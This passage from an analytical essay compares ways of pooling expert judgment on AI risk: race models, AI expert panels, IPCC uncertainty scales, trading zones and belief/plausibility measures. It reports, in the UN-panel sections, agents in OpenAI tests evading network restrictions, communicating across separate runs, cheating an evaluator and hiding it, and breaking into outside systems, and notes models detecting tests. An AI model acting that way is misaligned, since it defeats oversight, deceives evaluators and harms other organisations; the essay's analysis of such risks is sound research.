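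Since nobody can check these models against real catastrophes, the workshop's participants favoured building several with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safety measure first, which may be all a regulator needs to know. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same few experts.

### Race models and the numbers they assume

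Game-theory models of competition between countries or companies could fill a gap in GATE and the new cyberattack models, but they usually assume the answers to the technical questions.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium. If a racing country wins, it avoids catastrophe with a probability that the model sets at 0.85. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth less, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose that losing safely is worth 0.5, that the countries have equal chances if both stop, and that a country racing alone wins 80% of the time:

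- If both stop, each can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78, so each is tempted to race.
- If both race, each can expect only 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.64.

If the probability of a safe outcome is 0.75 instead of 0.85, racing alone is worth only 0.70, so a country that expects its rival to stop should stop too. A modest disagreement between AI safety researchers about this probability can therefore reverse the advice to governments.

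*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody if everyone would suffer equally from it, whoever caused it, because the loss cancels out when a country compares moving first with waiting. The moratorium model's conclusion is less bleak, probably because a country that stops and still wins avoids the catastrophe. Political scientists and AI safety researchers would need to work out together how much one country's restraint lowers the risk.

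*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow AI development without government intervention. Each company continuously chooses a speed between a complete pause and a full race. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate that the companies can't increase by spending more on safety. In the strategy the paper analyzes, a company that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up.

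Models of relations between states make similar simplifications. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether a state would break an agreement on AI and takes the probability that a race ends in disaster as an input. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps how two nations build up their own AI resources and undermine each other's, but its diagrams are qualitative and it measures national power by computing capacity.

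A fuller model could take the speed of AI progress from something like GATE and the chance of building safe systems from something like Carlsmith's third step. Each would have to affect the other, because racing leaves less time for safety research, and governments that saw the danger growing might slow down. Carlsmith's fifth step depends heavily on this kind of response. He notes that well-known nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the US. A race model with a fixed safety figure can't represent a government that learns from an accident.

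## Standing panels of experts from several fields

A government can learn from an accident only if someone it trusts works out what happened and explains what it means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed published research since 1988, does much of this work for climate policy. Four groups of experts have tried to do something similar for AI.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on long-term futures in 2008. Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which began in 2014 and publishes a report every five years. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The newest body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, first met in March 2026. These bodies have to settle on a text, whereas a Delphi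 study can publish its participants' answers as statistics, so it matters who chose the members and who makes the final decisions about the wording.

| | Who chose the members | Main fields | Who settles the text | Where dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel | AAAI's president | AI research | The two co-chairs | "Some panelists", unnamed |
| AI100 | A standing committee | AI, with some law and social science | Each study panel | Nowhere separate |
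| International AI Safety Report | The chair; governments nominate advisers | AI, with some economics and policy | The chair | Footnotes or an appendix, if advisers ask |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | AI, with some health, ethics and policy | The panel, by "broad consensus" | A general disclaimer |

### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the first panel while he was AAAI's president, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including both chairs. Nearly all were computer scientists, although Margaret Boden also worked in philosophy and psychology, and Edwina Rissland in law. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the distant future.

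After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met for three days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, thought the comparison was limited because the biologists had recently paused their research over its fast pace, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

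The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One of its three subgroups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman's interim report gave no probabilities or dates, and it didn't include the number of members who disagreed. Some panelists wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better, but that doesn't show whether those panelists believed one would happen.

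Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. The panel therefore mostly lacked the people who took them most seriously. The 2025 Delphi study had the opposite selection problem, because it recruited people who already worked on AI's harms. According to Selman, many AI researchers had changed their minds five years after the meeting, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. The panelists were well placed to judge how fast AI was moving in 2009, but they could infer little from that about how fast it would move later.

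The subgroup on shorter-term problems did better. It believed nobody had yet used AI to build malware that learns about its targets, but warned that criminals and hostile governments might. The UN panel reported in 2026 that criminals were using AI to help with cyberattacks. The subgroup on law and ethics recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, few of whom were on its own panel.

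### AI100 and its five-year reports

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the Stanford project, known as AI100, back to the AAAI panel. The standing committee that runs it includes specialists in sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science, and convenes a new study panel for each report. AI100 says it returns to the same questions every five years, which should make it easy to see how expert opinion has changed.

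The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in 2016. Five of its 17 panel members had been on the AAAI panel, but the group also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. The panel saw no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. They wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

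That was a fair description of AI in 2016 and for several years afterward. By the summer of 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests were working around their restrictions to pursue goals that conflicted with what people intended. Those goals may not have been lasting enough to count, and the panel never said how long "the near future" was. But a reader who wanted to know about life in 2030 would have worried too little about what AI agents might do.

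The computer scientist Michael Littman chaired the panel for the 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. According to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study*, the report's main message was that AI had reached a turning point and that people needed to pay attention to its everyday uses and its abuse. That judgment has held up well. The UN panel cites more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025, and a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024.

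Littman's panel also listed independent mathematical discovery among the challenges that AI had yet to meet. That was true in 2021, but five years later, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*, Claude and a human collaborator proved the Riemann hypothesis. A report published every five years can describe a slow change in public attitudes but can miss most of a rapid change in the technology. Mike Wooldridge, another computer scientist, chairs the panel for the 2026 report, which AI100 was still describing in May as coming soon.

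### A chair with the final word

At Bletchley, governments agreed that they urgently needed a shared international understanding of what the most advanced AI could do and what risks it posed. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, to chair a report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

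The rules for the first edition appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They work as follows:

1. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Governments nominate members of a separate advisory panel, who comment on drafts at two or more meetings.
3. The chair and the secretariat look for wording that all the nominees can accept. If they can't find any, the chair decides.
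4. Nominees see a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments can therefore comment on the report but not veto it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update between the two editions, describes the nominees' contribution as "technical feedback only". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

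The arrangement is quick, and it avoids weakening sentences until every government accepts them. But it gives a great deal of power to one person, Bengio, who is well known for worrying about AI. The choice of contributors partly makes up for this. Senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears; Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*; and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add little to growth.

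The rules also require the report to explain where experts disagree and why. The 2025 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It describes a broad consensus that the systems of the time weren't capable of this. For the next several years, it reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition still judges that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, but adds that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

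This wording is much more informative than the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism". It separates the experts' agreement about the present from their disagreement about the future. The third camp also shows that someone can support precautions without expecting a disaster. But readers can't tell how many experts are in each camp, or whether "modest" means 1% or 15%.

The interim report explained more fully why experts disagreed. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), they differed about the risks partly because they disagreed about what society would do to reduce them and how well that would work. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also disagreed more about what would follow advanced AI than about when it would arrive.

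### The UN panel's first year

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Many are computer scientists, but they also include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the social psychologist Sonia Livingstone and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio. Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and don't need the UN's approval for what they publish.

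The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend policies. It is not allowed to consider military AI, which excludes much of what security scholars could contribute, including work on most questions about a race between armed forces.

By early December 2026, the panel had published a preliminary report and at least two thematic briefs. It wrote the preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The panel says that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. This lets 40 people from very different backgrounds sign one document, but readers don't know which points members rejected, or how many rejected each one.

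The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September. It was about the incident at OpenAI. According to the brief, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They also communicated between runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on both companies' accounts and on an investigation by METR.

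*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report's definition is narrower because it requires that there be no clear way to regain control. Someone could argue that the OpenAI agents met the panel's definition for a few weeks, but they didn't meet the narrower one, because people stopped them. Two experts using different definitions could therefore disagree about how likely loss of control is even if they expect the same things to happen.

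The second brief, described in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, appeared by 20 November. It covers what countries need to benefit from AI, and finds that they can do so without building frontier models.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are less independent than they look. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other, and at least two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the report's 2025 edition. The UN panel's preliminary report also cites the 2026 edition. A government therefore shouldn't treat agreement between the two as the same conclusion reached by separate groups.

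Bengio's other activities may also blur the line between assessing evidence and recommending policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that two days after the panel published its brief, he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. Governments that oppose licensing may now be less willing to trust the brief, but a panel that barred anyone with strong views would lose many of its best members.

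### How the IPCC expresses uncertainty

Climate scientists face a similar problem. Hundreds of authors from different fields have to describe findings that range from near certainty to guesswork, and since 2010 the IPCC has asked all of them to use the same two scales, known as calibrated language.

The first scale measures confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The second scale expresses the probability of an outcome in fixed words:

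| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors normally use the second scale only if they have high confidence in the evidence behind the probability. For example, someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have little confidence in any probability they give for a coin they have never seen.

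Fixed terms let readers follow a judgment from one report to the next. The IPCC considered it "likely" in 2001, and "very likely" in 2007, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2013 it considered it "extremely likely", an additional term meaning a probability of at least 95%, that humans had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. By 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. Nobody can trace the AI panels' views on loss of control in this way, because "overall skepticism" in 2009 and "modest" probability in 2025 have no agreed meaning.

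The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that American volunteers often took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

### Why AI panels have not adopted the scales

None of the four AI bodies appears to use the IPCC's scales. One reason is that climate scientists can derive many of their probabilities from measurements and from dozens of models tested against past temperatures. AI researchers have nothing comparable for human extinction or loss of control. In its September brief, the UN panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control because it judged that no reliable estimate existed. The IPCC's rules would probably have led to the same decision, since they discourage authors from basing probabilities on weak evidence.

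The probability terms would also be too coarse for the most disputed questions. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. On the IPCC's scale, 20% is "unlikely". The sceptics' figure is "exceptionally unlikely", but it also counts as "unlikely" because the range for that term starts at zero. A panel of both groups could therefore unanimously call the catastrophe "unlikely".

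Speed is another obstacle. IPCC reports take years, and governments must approve the summaries line by line. In 2014 they removed from one summary the charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept them. The process can also stall before writing begins. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timeline for the next set of reports. An AI panel that worked this way would publish its assessment of a model after most people had stopped using it.

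The UN panel could still use the IPCC's confidence scale, which doesn't require probabilities. It already makes similar judgments in ordinary language. It is sure that AI raises productivity in many well-defined writing and coding tasks, but says researchers can't yet tell whether these gains will add up to faster growth for whole economies. On that scale, the first finding might be rated high confidence and the second low. Rating every finding this way would take some effort, but it would force the panel to say how much evidence it had.

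The panel's treatment of employment shows why labeling the strength of evidence would be useful. The panel reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, whereas Danish data showed effects close to zero. It takes this difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The panel may be right, but the Danish study wasn't limited to young workers, so age or method could also explain the difference. With a label of "limited evidence", readers would have known that the explanation was tentative.

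### Do consensus reports hide disagreement?

Critics of consensus often point to the IPCC's forecast of sea levels. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought scientists didn't yet understand it well enough. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues objected in *Science* that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to play down the most dangerous possibilities. The IPCC had mentioned the omission, but many readers remembered only the range. In 2013 the IPCC included more of the ice, and its range for the end of the century was 26 to 82 centimetres.

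AI panels have the same incentive to leave out what they can't agree on. The AAAI panel left out almost all of its disagreements. The later bodies have mostly reported that experts disagree. The UN panel's September brief, for example, says that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, while others think it highly unlikely.

That sentence acknowledges the disagreement but gives very little information about it. It would be true whether one or 39 of the panel's 40 members thought extinction plausible. Readers could take "some experts" to mean a small minority when it means half of the field, or the reverse. The sentence also leaves out the experts' reasons. A survey that reported the members' median answer and the spread of their answers would be more informative about the extent of the disagreement, even though nobody can check the numbers.

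Counting opinions also misses disagreements over what the report should be about. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a problem with the AI agents' goals. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules poorly, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. They think the law should hold companies liable for such failures, whatever the chance of extinction.

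Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related complaint about the preliminary report, which defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. The OECD's 2019 definition still referred to objectives that humans set. Salvaggio argues that the panel's attempt to be neutral led it to take a political position without admitting it.

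Both criticisms are partly fair. The panel does discuss liability, and it acknowledges that companies' choices about training and deployment produce the behaviour it describes. But a group will lead readers towards technical solutions if it writes about "misaligned agents" and towards legal ones if it writes about "negligent companies". Footnotes let dissenters object to a sentence but not to the choice of subject, and none of the four bodies has a procedure for recording that second kind of disagreement.

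### Agreeing on evidence without agreeing on a forecast

Defenders of these reports can reply that governments need a common account of the facts more than a common forecast. Tucker and colleagues, for example, reject the panel's interpretation of the OpenAI incident but don't dispute that the agents broke into another company's systems. Someone who expects human extinction and someone who considers the idea absurd can both conclude from these facts that companies should test such agents more securely.

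The preliminary report also notes that government experts mostly see only the safety data that AI companies choose to share, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. These facts support independent testing on almost any view of the future, much as *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* could agree on audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. A country with no AI companies and few AI researchers may more readily accept an account written by 40 people from 37 countries than one from a laboratory in California.

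But the reply works only for policies worth having on almost any forecast. It doesn't help a government decide whether to halt the training of more capable models, which might be well worth the expense if the chance of catastrophe were 20% but not if it were 0.1%. If the panel doesn't give a probability, ministers will use their own or that of whichever expert they happen to trust.

Officials can also exaggerate how much a panel has agreed on. When the preliminary report came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in a UN statement that its findings were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel's mandate is to summarise existing research, and not all its members endorsed every finding.

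A panel could publish both an agreed account and a forecast without pretending that its members agree on the forecast. Before drafting began, each member could privately write down probabilities for a few clearly defined events, and the panel could publish all the answers beside the text. Forty people could do this in an afternoon. Some of the forecasts should cover events that could happen within the members' three-year term, such as another break-in by AI agents at an outside company, so that the panel would know by 2029 which members had been most accurate. The main obstacle may be political, because a member whose government is building AI as fast as it can might not want to put a number on the danger, even anonymously.

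## How fields cooperate without agreeing

The members of the UN panel signed one report without agreeing on everything in it. Historians and sociologists have found that scientists often work together like this, sometimes for decades. Two of their theories help explain how computer scientists, economists and officials can use the same measures of AI while understanding them differently, and why that is riskier in forecasting than in most joint work.

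### Trading zones and the hydrogen bomb

A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different theories and methods work together through a limited shared language. Galison's *Trading Zone* takes the idea from anthropologists, who found that two peoples can agree on rules for exchanging goods even if the goods mean different things to each. Traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for doing business. If children grow up speaking the pidgin, it can expand into a creole, which is a full language.

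Galison argued that scientists with different theories can communicate, even if a word like "mass" changes its meaning from one theory to the next. In the early 1900s, Albert Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz had incompatible ideas about the mass of an electron. But both accepted that experiments on fast electrons could test their theories, and Lorentz was ready to give his up when the first results went against it. They had a test that mattered to both sides, which the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration mostly lacked.

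Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* describes a larger example. After the Second World War, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb would work. They couldn't solve the equations, and no laboratory could reach a hundred million degrees. So they used early computers to simulate the reactions with random numbers, a method they named Monte Carlo.

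Two inventors of the Monte Carlo method, Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis, explained it with the card game solitaire. The chance of winning is too hard to calculate, but you can estimate it by playing many games and counting the wins. Similarly, a computer can follow one neutron at a time through a lump of plutonium, choosing at random whether the neutron bounces off a nucleus, sticks to it or splits it. The method also works for problems that involve no chance, such as estimating how much of a 20-dimensional cube lies inside some shape. Dividing each side of the cube into ten parts gives 10²⁰ small cubes, which is too many to check, but you can estimate the share inside the shape to within about one percentage point by checking 10,000 of them at random.

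The people who used the Monte Carlo method disagreed about what it was. Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought it came closer to nature than differential equations did, because nature is itself random. Many statisticians thought it was just a familiar sampling technique. Two applied mathematicians considered it a last resort and wanted to remove as much of the randomness as they could. Yet they all learned the same procedures for producing random-looking numbers and reducing the error in a result, so a chemical engineer could discuss a simulation with a nuclear physicist even as their fields grew apart. Galison compares these procedures to a pidgin that had become a creole by the 1960s, when simulation had its own experts and journals.

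### Boundary objects in a museum

People can also cooperate through things they share. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which opened in 1908. Its founder, Annie Alexander, wanted to record California's vanishing wildlife. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theory that environmental change drives evolution. Administrators wanted prestige for the university, and the trappers who sold animals to the museum wanted money.

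Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions for preserving and labelling animals, and had them record where and when they caught each one. He didn't try to interest the trappers in evolution. People could follow the instructions without knowing what the records were for, although not everyone followed them. Alexander complained about a trapper who could hardly be persuaded to stop killing animals by hitting them on the head, which broke their skulls.

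Star and Griesemer call the specimens and records boundary objects. A boundary object is a thing, measure or concept that several groups use together while each understands it in its own way. They found four kinds at the museum:

- **Repositories** are ordered collections, such as the museum itself, from which each group takes what it needs.
- **Ideal types** are concepts vague enough to fit many cases. A species, for example, doesn't exactly describe any one animal.
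- **Coincident boundaries** have the same outline but different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while biologists' maps showed ecological zones.
- **Standardised forms** collect the same information from everyone.

Groups define a boundary object loosely when they use it together and precisely when each uses it for its own work. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star later complained that people who borrowed the idea had focused on its flexible meaning and neglected this movement between loose and precise versions.

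### Four kinds of trading zone

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worked with Michael Gorman, who studies scientific collaboration, to classify trading zones by whether people cooperate willingly and whether their cultures merge. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* summarises the four kinds:

| | Cultures stay separate | Cultures merge |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | Fractionated: groups share objects, or rely on people who can talk to both sides | Inter-language: a pidgin grows into a creole |
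| Forced | Enforced: an elite uses its expertise without explaining it to the others | Subversive: one group's language overwhelms the other's |

Most projects that combine forecasts about AI are fractionated. But a panel made up mostly of computer scientists, as all four standing bodies are, could gradually and unintentionally become subversive. Its lawyers and economists might start to describe every problem as a property of AI models, which is roughly what critics of the UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident objected to.

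### Talking like a physicist

A fractionated zone benefits from people with interactional expertise, the ability to speak a field's language without practising in the field. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the term to the years Collins spent among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves.

In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. A scientist on the project thought the team first needed to do more research on noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough, because making the detector a hundred times longer would provide nearly all the remaining improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the detector that the large version would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that adding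 it could introduce new noise, though he considered this a routine engineering problem. An outsider who had read only a good summary of the project would probably not have known to ask about power recycling.

Collins and Evans test this ability with the imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one. They began with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. They later tested people who had been blind from an early age. They expected to find the point at which talk could no longer make up for missing experience, and were surprised not to find it.

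Collins himself took the test in 2005, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. Of nine physicists who compared his answers with a real physicist's, seven couldn't tell which was which and two picked Collins as the physicist. The conditions helped him, since the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out signs of personal style. He had also spent nearly a decade in the field. No panel on AI can give its economists that long, and a short briefing might even do harm. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a science when they don't.

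People who can't judge another field's claims have to decide whom to trust, and Reyes Galindo (2014) considers trust fundamental to how separate sciences share knowledge. Fluency makes that decision easier, but a fluent person can still be wrong. For example, Collins asked Barish a good question, but the large detectors still reached their planned sensitivity a few years later.

### What three professions read into one number

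AI forecasters share several measures that work like boundary objects. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, resembles a standardised form. A computer scientist can use it to predict performance, an economist can treat it as an investment, and an official can write it into a law. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But algorithms keep improving, so GATE uses effective compute, which adjusts for that improvement. If the operations needed for a given result halve every year, a model trained at the legal threshold three years from now will be as capable as one trained with eight times as many operations today.

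"Artificial general intelligence" is more like an ideal type. The term's vagueness helped rival camps sign a joint statement about it, but it also meant that the organisers of the expert panel had to add percentages and a cost limit before they could ask when it would arrive.

The length of the tasks an AI system can finish is a more precise measure, but people in different professions can still draw very different conclusions from it. Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

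A computer scientist will probably see a test score as a point on a trend and extend the line. That is a reasonable way to forecast the next score, as long as the test's tasks still resemble the work people care about.

An economist may see an eight-hour task as a day's wages. Ten such tasks would take a person 80 hours. If the system completes eight of them, and a person needs one hour to check each result and eight to redo each failure, the total is 26 hours, which saves about two thirds of the time. If checking takes five hours per task, the total is 66 hours and the saving is less than a fifth. The system's score is the same in both cases, so an economist also needs to know how long the work takes to check.

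The eight hours refer to how long the work would take a human. The system might finish it in 20 minutes, and its score doesn't show whether it will stay within its permissions. A policy official may wrongly conclude that the system can work for a whole day without supervision, and want stricter rules from that point on.

The measure still helps all three, because they can forecast when a system will reach eight hours and later check who was right. A forecasting question has to be precise in common use, or people will answer different questions and nobody will be able to score the answers. Grinnell's concepts could stay loose at the museum because each group did its own work with them.

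### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

People who estimate the probability of doom, often written "p(doom)", mean different things by "doom". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the word "probability" the deeper problem. A single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophes is mostly ignorance.

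Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn points out that you could give three different answers about whether the next roll will be a star:

| | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One side of the six definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | Two sides definitely don't, so up to four could | 4/6 |
| Probability | One of the three sides you have seen has a star | 1/3 |

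Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If you saw the other three sides, the gap would close and all three answers would be the same.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The expert's probability is C/(C + N), and the plausibility of catastrophe is C plus ignorance. An expert who says 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes the plausibility 25%, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which makes the plausibility 99.7%. Lohn also shows that the two camps in the 2023 project, whose first forecasts differed by a factor of about 250, could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only about the evidence against it. Lohn acknowledges that their written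 arguments suggest otherwise.

When ignorance is high, the probabilities in this scheme can change a lot in response to small changes in an expert's view. If the second expert's N rose from 0.003 to 0.009, the probability would fall from 25% to 10%, even though the expert's view had hardly changed. Even the die's 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would put the probability at 5/12.

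Combining experts' judgments is at least as hard as choosing a rule for pooling probabilities. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining percentage in each case represents ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If it represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming.

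### The case for keeping single probabilities

Someone who has to act needs to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $4 million if the die shows a star. It is worth buying if the chance of a star is above 25%. Belief is below 25% and plausibility is above it, so the two bounds don't settle whether to buy the precaution. A probability of 1/3 is above the threshold, so it would justify buying it.

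Forecasters can also learn from having their probabilities scored. Someone who gives every event a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 will never be wrong, but their forecasts contain no information. Lohn concedes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities, which may make them more accurate.

Probabilities can represent ignorance too, if people also say how new evidence would change them. Suppose you expect stars to be as common on the hidden sides as on those you have seen. Turning over a fourth side would raise your probability from 1/3 to 1/2 if it had a star and lower it to 1/4 if it didn't. Someone who had seen all six sides, two of them with stars, would also say 1/3 but would have nothing left to learn. Value of information, which the 2023 project used, measures this difference.

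Lohn considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but their everyday meanings could easily mislead people. A minister who hears that a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible may think it is almost certain. The figure means only that there is very little evidence against the catastrophe, which would also be true of many other things nobody understands.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This is good advice even for someone who rejects the mathematics, because the answers would help distinguish an expert who has strong reasons for saying 25% from one who is mostly guessing.

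### How to tell whether cooperation improves forecasts

A trading zone can be productive and still give wrong answers. Galison says this kind of coordination doesn't guarantee progress towards the truth. In April 1946, after a computer had processed more than a million punched cards, scientists meeting at Los Alamos were cautiously optimistic that the hydrogen bomb would explode as designed. Better calculations in 1950 showed that the design wouldn't work.

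*Techniques for overcoming difficult interdisciplinary dialogue in expert panels* (Caby, 2023) draws on trading zones and interactional expertise to help panel members talk to one another. To find out whether better dialogue also improves forecasts, researchers would have to score the panels' forecasts against those from a cheaper method.

Organisers could randomly assign economists and AI researchers to three forecasting conditions. In the first, participants would forecast alone, and the organisers would average their answers. In the second, participants would also work through precise definitions and borderline cases until they classified the cases the same way. In the third, they would do all this and discuss the questions with someone fluent in both fields. The questions would have to draw on knowledge from both fields and have answers within a year or two, such as what share of a company's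 customer complaints AI will resolve without human help.

If the second group beat the first, shared definitions would be worth the months organisers spend writing them. If the third did no better than the second, a panel could do without someone who knows both fields' terminology. As in the experiments on discussion, the researchers should compare the groups' averages as well as individual scores.

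## Why informed groups go on disagreeing

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence on why people still disagree after hearing each other out comes from the projects themselves. They combined very different things, and each left some disagreement:

| Case | What it combined | What it produced | What people still disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | Anonymous ratings by 272 experts | Probabilities of harm for 24 risks | The chance of the worst outcomes, and who is responsible |
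| Tournament, 2022 | Teams of experts and superforecasters | Forecasts up to 2100, with reasons | Extinction caused by AI: 3% or 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics | A ranking of possible cruxes | Existential catastrophe: 20% or 0.12% |
| Joint statement, 2025 | Two rival forecasts | Eleven points of agreement | When strong AGI will arrive |
| Survey of economists and AI specialists, 2025–26 | Several professions' answers to the same questions | Forecasts for three scenarios | What the same AI progress would do to jobs |
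| GATE, 2025 | Models of computing, automation and growth | Growth rates for chosen assumptions | How much the hardest tasks hold back growth |
| Carlsmith's six steps, 2021 | Judgments that belong to several fields | A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 | Reviewers' estimates ran from 0.00002% to 77% |
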